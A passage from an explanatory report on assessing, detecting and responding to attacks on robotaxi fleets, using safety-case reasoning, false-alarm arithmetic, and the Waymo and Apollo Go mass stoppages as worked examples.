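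The safety case and the cybersecurity case can therefore both rely on an assumption that neither supports. The safety case may assume that no one tampers with the sensor data, while the cybersecurity case covers the network and assumes that the sensor readings are accurate. Each may be sound given its own assumptions. A reviewer can check for such gaps by listing the assumptions of both together and identifying which document, if either, supports each one.

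### What developers have published

Developers have mostly published the structure of their safety cases rather than the evidence, which contains trade secrets and could help attackers. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), for example, groups hazards into those that arise from the vehicle's architecture, its behaviour on the road and the operation of the service. A later paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, lists 12 criteria, including cybersecurity, for deciding whether a new version is ready for deployment.

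If cybersecurity has its own criterion, someone has to take responsibility for it before each release. A company should also decide in advance who is responsible for attacks that don't involve hacking, such as a crowd boxing in a car.

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, published an outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. Five claims support it: that the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and that the company is trustworthy. The resilience claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in cases of reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, comes closest to covering malicious acts.

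This claim is possible to defend because it covers only "reasonably foreseeable" misuse, and no company can test for misuse it can't foresee. But that wording excludes unanticipated attacks almost by definition. The claim that the vehicle is fail-safe might cover some of them, if the truck responds safely to a blinded sensor regardless of the cause. An outsider can't judge how many it covers without seeing the evidence.

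### Whether to state confidence as a number

Some researchers propose calculating confidence in a safety case from the confidence in each of its premises. Suppose the robotaxi company is 95% confident in each of its five premises, and the bound holds if all five are true. If doubts about the premises are independent, the confidence in the bound is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they are not, it could be from 75% to 95%.

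The result also depends on how the authors divide the argument into premises when they draw the diagram. If they split the speed premise into "the circuit works" and "the speed reading is correct", and assign 95% to each, there are six premises and the confidence falls to 74%, even though the car hasn't changed. Authors who wanted a higher figure could get one by merging premises.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods in 2017. They found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice, and constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible results. Proponents had usually supported a method with an example in which the answer looked reasonable, which is a weak test.

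The argument in favour of numbers is that small doubts can account for most of the risk. Suppose a successful attack costs at most $50,000 while the bound holds, and $20 million on average if it doesn't. With 99% confidence in the bound, the expected cost of a successful attack is no more than

0.99 × $50,000 + 0.01 × $20 million = $249,500

About four-fifths of this total comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Halving the bound to $25,000 would reduce the total to $224,750, while raising the confidence to 99.9% would reduce it to $69,950. The company should therefore spend its money on checking the premises. Readers could not work this out from a report that only called the confidence "high".

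It seems reasonable to use such figures to compare plans but to distrust them as a measure of safety. The 99% is somebody's judgement, and people have little experience of how often a bound fails against new attacks. For the strategy based on a list, there is no basis even for this kind of judgement, because whoever makes the safety case would have to state how confident they are that no serious attack is missing from the list.

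### Guarding against a case that proves what its authors want

In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the danger. Many people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years. More than 40% of the hazards were still open when the contractor handed over its work, and the independent adviser had supported that work without reading the contractor's reports.

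The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, because they tend to look for evidence that it is safe and explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

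This bias is especially harmful when assessing the risk of attacks, because attackers don't share it. Years without a serious attack could persuade an operator that its fleet is secure, much as years of flying persuaded people that the Nimrod was safe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Other reformers have tried to make the search for doubts part of the method. In eliminative argumentation, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, authors list the reasons to doubt each claim and gain confidence by eliminating them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 also makes searching for such reasons, called defeaters, part of writing the case. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to keep searching until they can credibly say that no new information would change the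 decision, and to record the doubts that remain.

That is a very high standard for security. An argument from a list of attacks can't meet it, because one new attack would change the decision. A bounding argument might meet it for a simple speed circuit, but is very unlikely to meet it for the sensors. The search for defeaters also has no natural end, so answering all eight on a list doesn't show that there is no ninth. It is still easier than searching for every possible attack, because each defeater has to break one of five known premises.

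For the robotaxi, part of the record might look like this:

| Defeater | Status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A false wheel-speed signal hides excessive speed | Answered: the circuit also reads the motor's speed | Repeat the tests if the motor changes |
| One action hides a person from both sets of sensors | Open: the team found no such action, but tried only 12 | Limit the speed to 10 km/h near schools |
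| A forged termination command stops all 300 cars | True: recovery would take almost four hours | Limit each command to 20 cars, and require a second person's approval for more |

The second row is the most useful for a regulator because the company admits it doesn't know whether the premise is true, and restricts the service to limit the harm if it is false. A safety case with no open defeaters should make a reviewer suspicious, particularly if the product is new.

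The reviewers need enough time, access and authority to change the outcome. The Nimrod's adviser was formally independent, and that was not enough. One way to organise the work is to have a separate team write the case against deployment, and to have the person deciding on deployment read both cases. The team can gather evidence through red-teaming that tries to violate the safety case's premises, by making the car exceed 20 km/h, making it drive at a dummy, keeping a volunteer inside for more than a minute, or stopping 21 cars at once.

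## Detecting and containing a new attack in service

If the threat model and safety case don't cover an attack and the red team didn't find it, the first sign of it may be a vehicle behaving oddly in the street. The harm then depends on how soon the operator notices and how it responds.

### Looking for effects instead of signatures

Many security tools search for signatures, the traces that known attacks leave. A new attack has no recorded signature, so the operator has to look for its effects.

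An attack can cause disagreement between sources that should agree. The map might show a stop sign that the camera doesn't detect, or the lidar might detect a wall where the radar detects open road. An attack can also produce physically implausible motion. If an object appears to get 10 metres closer in a tenth of a second, its closing speed is 360 km/h, and the reading is probably false. A careful attacker can evade checks for these effects, as Khan and colleagues did with a simulated camera-and-lidar attack and ud din and Ahmed did with false lane readings.

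Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine three checks that need no signature. A steering check (c) compares the curve the car planned with the curve it drove. A collision check (t) measures how soon the car would hit something. A lidar check (s) measures how far the readings depart from their normal pattern. Each gives a value from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most worrying:

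score = 1 − (1 − 0.3c) × (1 − 0.4t) × (1 − 0.3s)

When the score exceeds 0.3, the software blends the planned action with a safer one, such as driving more slowly, instead of stopping the car.

In simulation, the researchers made a false object appear 4 metres ahead for five seconds at a time. The car crashed or left the road in 11% of attacked runs, compared with 20% for the best rival system. A human had to take over in 3% of attacked runs, compared with 17% for the rival. When the researchers used false steering and acceleration commands instead, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs.

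Wasif and colleagues intend one strong anomaly to be enough to push the score over the threshold, but the lidar check alone can raise it only to 0.3, which doesn't exceed the threshold. If an attacker erases a pedestrian from the lidar data and the collision check relies on the same lidar, the road will look clear, the collision check will stay low, and the car may not respond. The three checks are also well suited to the two simulated attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how they would handle an attack such as a printed instruction.

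Some attacks become apparent only when a company compares data from several vehicles. A car that misses a stop sign because of a sticker may not detect an error, but if five cars behave oddly at the same junction in one afternoon, the company has good reason to inspect it. People outside the company can also help if their reports reach someone who can act on them. A resident may notice tape on a lens, and a researcher may report a weakness before anyone exploits it.

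### Why most alarms are false

Waymo's robotaxis keep encountering situations that they have no script to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A detector that reacts to anything unusual will react to these situations as well as to attacks.

Suppose a fleet makes 20,000 trips a day, and two of them involve an attack. A detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary trips. On an average day, it produces 1.8 true alarms and 200 false ones. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, staff spend about 34 hours a day on them, nearly all of it on false alarms, and may well dismiss a real one.

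The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the share of trips with an attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here the result is 0.9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 trips to about 1 in 11,000.

The operator could wait until two different detectors agree before acting. If each had the rates above and their errors were independent, they would agree on two false alarms a day and catch 81% of attacks, so about 45% of alarms would be real. But heavy rain can disrupt a camera and a lidar at the same time. If the second detector repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms, 40 a day remain.

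### What each hour of delay costs

While the operator is checking alarms, vehicles keep driving past the cause. For an altered road sign, the exposure is

unsafe passes = vehicles per hour × share of passes that are unsafe × hours until the danger ends

If 40 vehicles an hour pass the sign and 3% of passes are unsafe, there will be 40 × 0.03 × 6 = 7.2 unsafe passes in six hours. If the operator takes all six hours to notice the sign but can then respond immediately, halving the detection time halves the number of unsafe passes to 3.6. Faster detection helps less when the response takes time. If the operator takes five hours to notice the sign and another hour to redirect its cars, halving the detection time means the cars still pass the sign for 3.5 hours, with 4.2 unsafe passes.

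An operator who looks for clusters of alarms has to decide how many alarms make a cluster. Suppose the 200 false alarms a day fall at random across 500 places, and every unsafe pass of the altered sign also raises an alarm. The sign then produces 1.2 alarms an hour.

| Alarms at one place in a day before someone investigates | False clusters across the city | Average time to notice the sign |
|---|---|---|
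| 3 | 4 a day | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 4 | 2 or 3 a week | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 5 | 1 a month | 4 hours 10 minutes |

Waiting for five alarms instead of three allows two more unsafe passes, but it saves staff from investigating about four false clusters a day. That seems worthwhile for a sign that causes few collisions, but not for an attack that could kill someone on the first pass.

False alarms also cluster. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports. A search for stopped cars would have found a large cluster there, even though there was no attacker.

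Detection is slower when companies don't share their alarms. If the 40 vehicles are split equally among four companies, each company gets 0.3 alarms an hour and needs an average of ten hours to reach three. If the companies pooled their alarms, they would reach three in an average of two and a half hours.

### Choosing a response

The operator often has to act before it knows what the attack is. The times in this table are rough.

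| Response | Time to take effect | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Close an area to the fleet | Minutes | People there lose the service, and anyone who can fake an incident can close a street |
| Lower the speed | Minutes | Slow cars hold up traffic |
| Stop the fleet | Minutes to hours | Cars may block roads and strand passengers |
| Patch the software | Days to months | The patch may add a fault or miss a variant of the attack |

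Closing the affected junction to the fleet is probably the best first response to an altered sign, because it keeps the cars away from the sign with little disruption and works even if nobody knows why the cars are misbehaving. It is much less useful against a trick that people can copy anywhere in the city. Lowering the speed from 50 to 30 km/h cuts a car's kinetic energy by 64%, which makes collisions less harmful but doesn't stop people from blocking the car.

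Stopping the whole fleet may be the only reasonable response if someone has taken over a shared server. It works best if the cars can park first, since a stopped car in a traffic lane may be what the attacker wants. Stopping a fleet safely can be difficult even with advance warning, which attackers don't usually give. When a storm approached the San Francisco area in November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m., but one car still blocked a flooded junction and the flood disabled another, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

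The first patch may not fix the cause of a failure. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The state's freeway ban took effect six days later. Regulators cited repeated incidents despite the company's corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). An operator should therefore keep a temporary restriction in place until the patched cars have passed tests that vary the original situation.

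### Two mass stoppages

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars stopping at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the junction. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

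Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Three days after the outage, it announced a software update that would give cars more information about power cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Some robotaxis had also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

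An attacker could exploit the same bottleneck, although the cause in this case was not hostile. Suppose 70 remote staff can each answer two requests per minute, or 140 in total. If 200 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits about 13 minutes. Security alarms will also be delayed if the same people check them.

The second stoppage was in Wuhan, China, where Baidu's Apollo Go service had more than 1,000 robotaxis. Caixin Global (2026) reports that cars began to stall at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. At least 100 stopped, a traffic police officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026). About 30 minutes later, an automated message in one car gave the cause as a "network issue", according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Other drivers rear-ended some of the stopped cars. One passenger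 spent nearly two hours on an elevated road and could not get effective help through the emergency button or the phone in the car, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026).

The next day, police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", and Apollo Go suspended its service across the city. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and resumed in July. Rides returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in early August. But in September the company still had not disclosed what triggered the failure, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

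The available evidence points to an accident, but the police finding was preliminary. 凤凰网 attributes the incident to the cars losing contact with their cloud platform, which a fault or sabotage could cause. Apollo Go's updated user terms list hacking among the known risks, alongside network failures and power cuts, but this is ordinary legal caution rather than evidence of an attack.

### Revising the assessment

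After an incident, the assessor should find out which assumption failed and what else depended on it. In Wuhan, the failed assumption may have been that a stopped car is a safe car. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggest that the safe stop had not adequately allowed for the effect of a large-scale failure on traffic. Another operator with a similar design could revise its own assessment like this:

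| Part of the assessment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of a lost connection | Moderate: a late passenger | Severe: rear-end collisions on fast roads |
| Feasibility of disconnecting many cars at once | Not rated | Open until engineers know the cause |
| Claim that the company clears a stopped car within 15 minutes | Supported by tests with one car | False if 100 cars stop |
| Claim that passengers can always reach help | Supported by a test of the emergency button | Unsupported when many people call at once |

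An accident can change the impact rating immediately, because it shows what happens when the connection fails. The feasibility rating has to wait until an investigation establishes how easily an outsider could cause the same failure. The assessor can trace these effects quickly if the original documents state the assumptions behind every rating and claim.

An unlisted attack should also reduce confidence in the assessment as a whole. Suppose a company is 80% confident that its threat model is good, in which case it expects a 1% chance of a serious unlisted attack in a year. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is badly incomplete, which would make such an attack 30% likely. If one happens in the first year, the probability that the model is badly incomplete rises to

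(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 88%

The company should then look for other gaps, because adding only the new attack to the list would probably leave most of them open.

It helps to decide in advance what will trigger a review, because managers may want to treat an embarrassing incident as a one-off. Sensible triggers include an attack missing from the threat model, more cars stopping at once than the safety case allows, a published attack on a sensor the fleet uses, and a repeat of a problem engineers thought they had fixed. The last of these would have triggered a review after the November incursions into construction zones.

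### Attacks that nobody counts

A company can't learn from an attack that it records as an ordinary fault. Vandalism is easy to recognise. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) describes a case that left a passenger helpless in the car. But a laser attack leaves nothing behind, and a sticker may be gone before anyone inspects the sign. Public databases depend on what companies and police disclose. OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026), for example, records a system failure, and the OECD would have had little basis for recording anything else. Reports under the UN rules will likewise include only the attacks that a manufacturer has recognised.

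Suppose a fleet suffers 40 attacks a year. Staff notice something odd in half of them and investigate a quarter of those thoroughly enough to find the cause. The company therefore records five attacks, and an analyst who uses its records will underestimate the attack rate by a factor of eight. If the company then doubles the share it investigates, it will record ten attacks, and attacks will appear to have increased even if there are still 40 a year.

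To estimate how many attacks it is missing, a company can take a random sample of incidents recorded as faults and investigate each one thoroughly. If two out of 100 turn out to be attacks, and the company records 5,000 faults a year, the best estimate is 100 hidden attacks a year, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 350. This estimate leaves out attacks that the investigators couldn't recognise, so the company should keep the raw sensor data from unexplained incidents and search it again when researchers publish a new technique.
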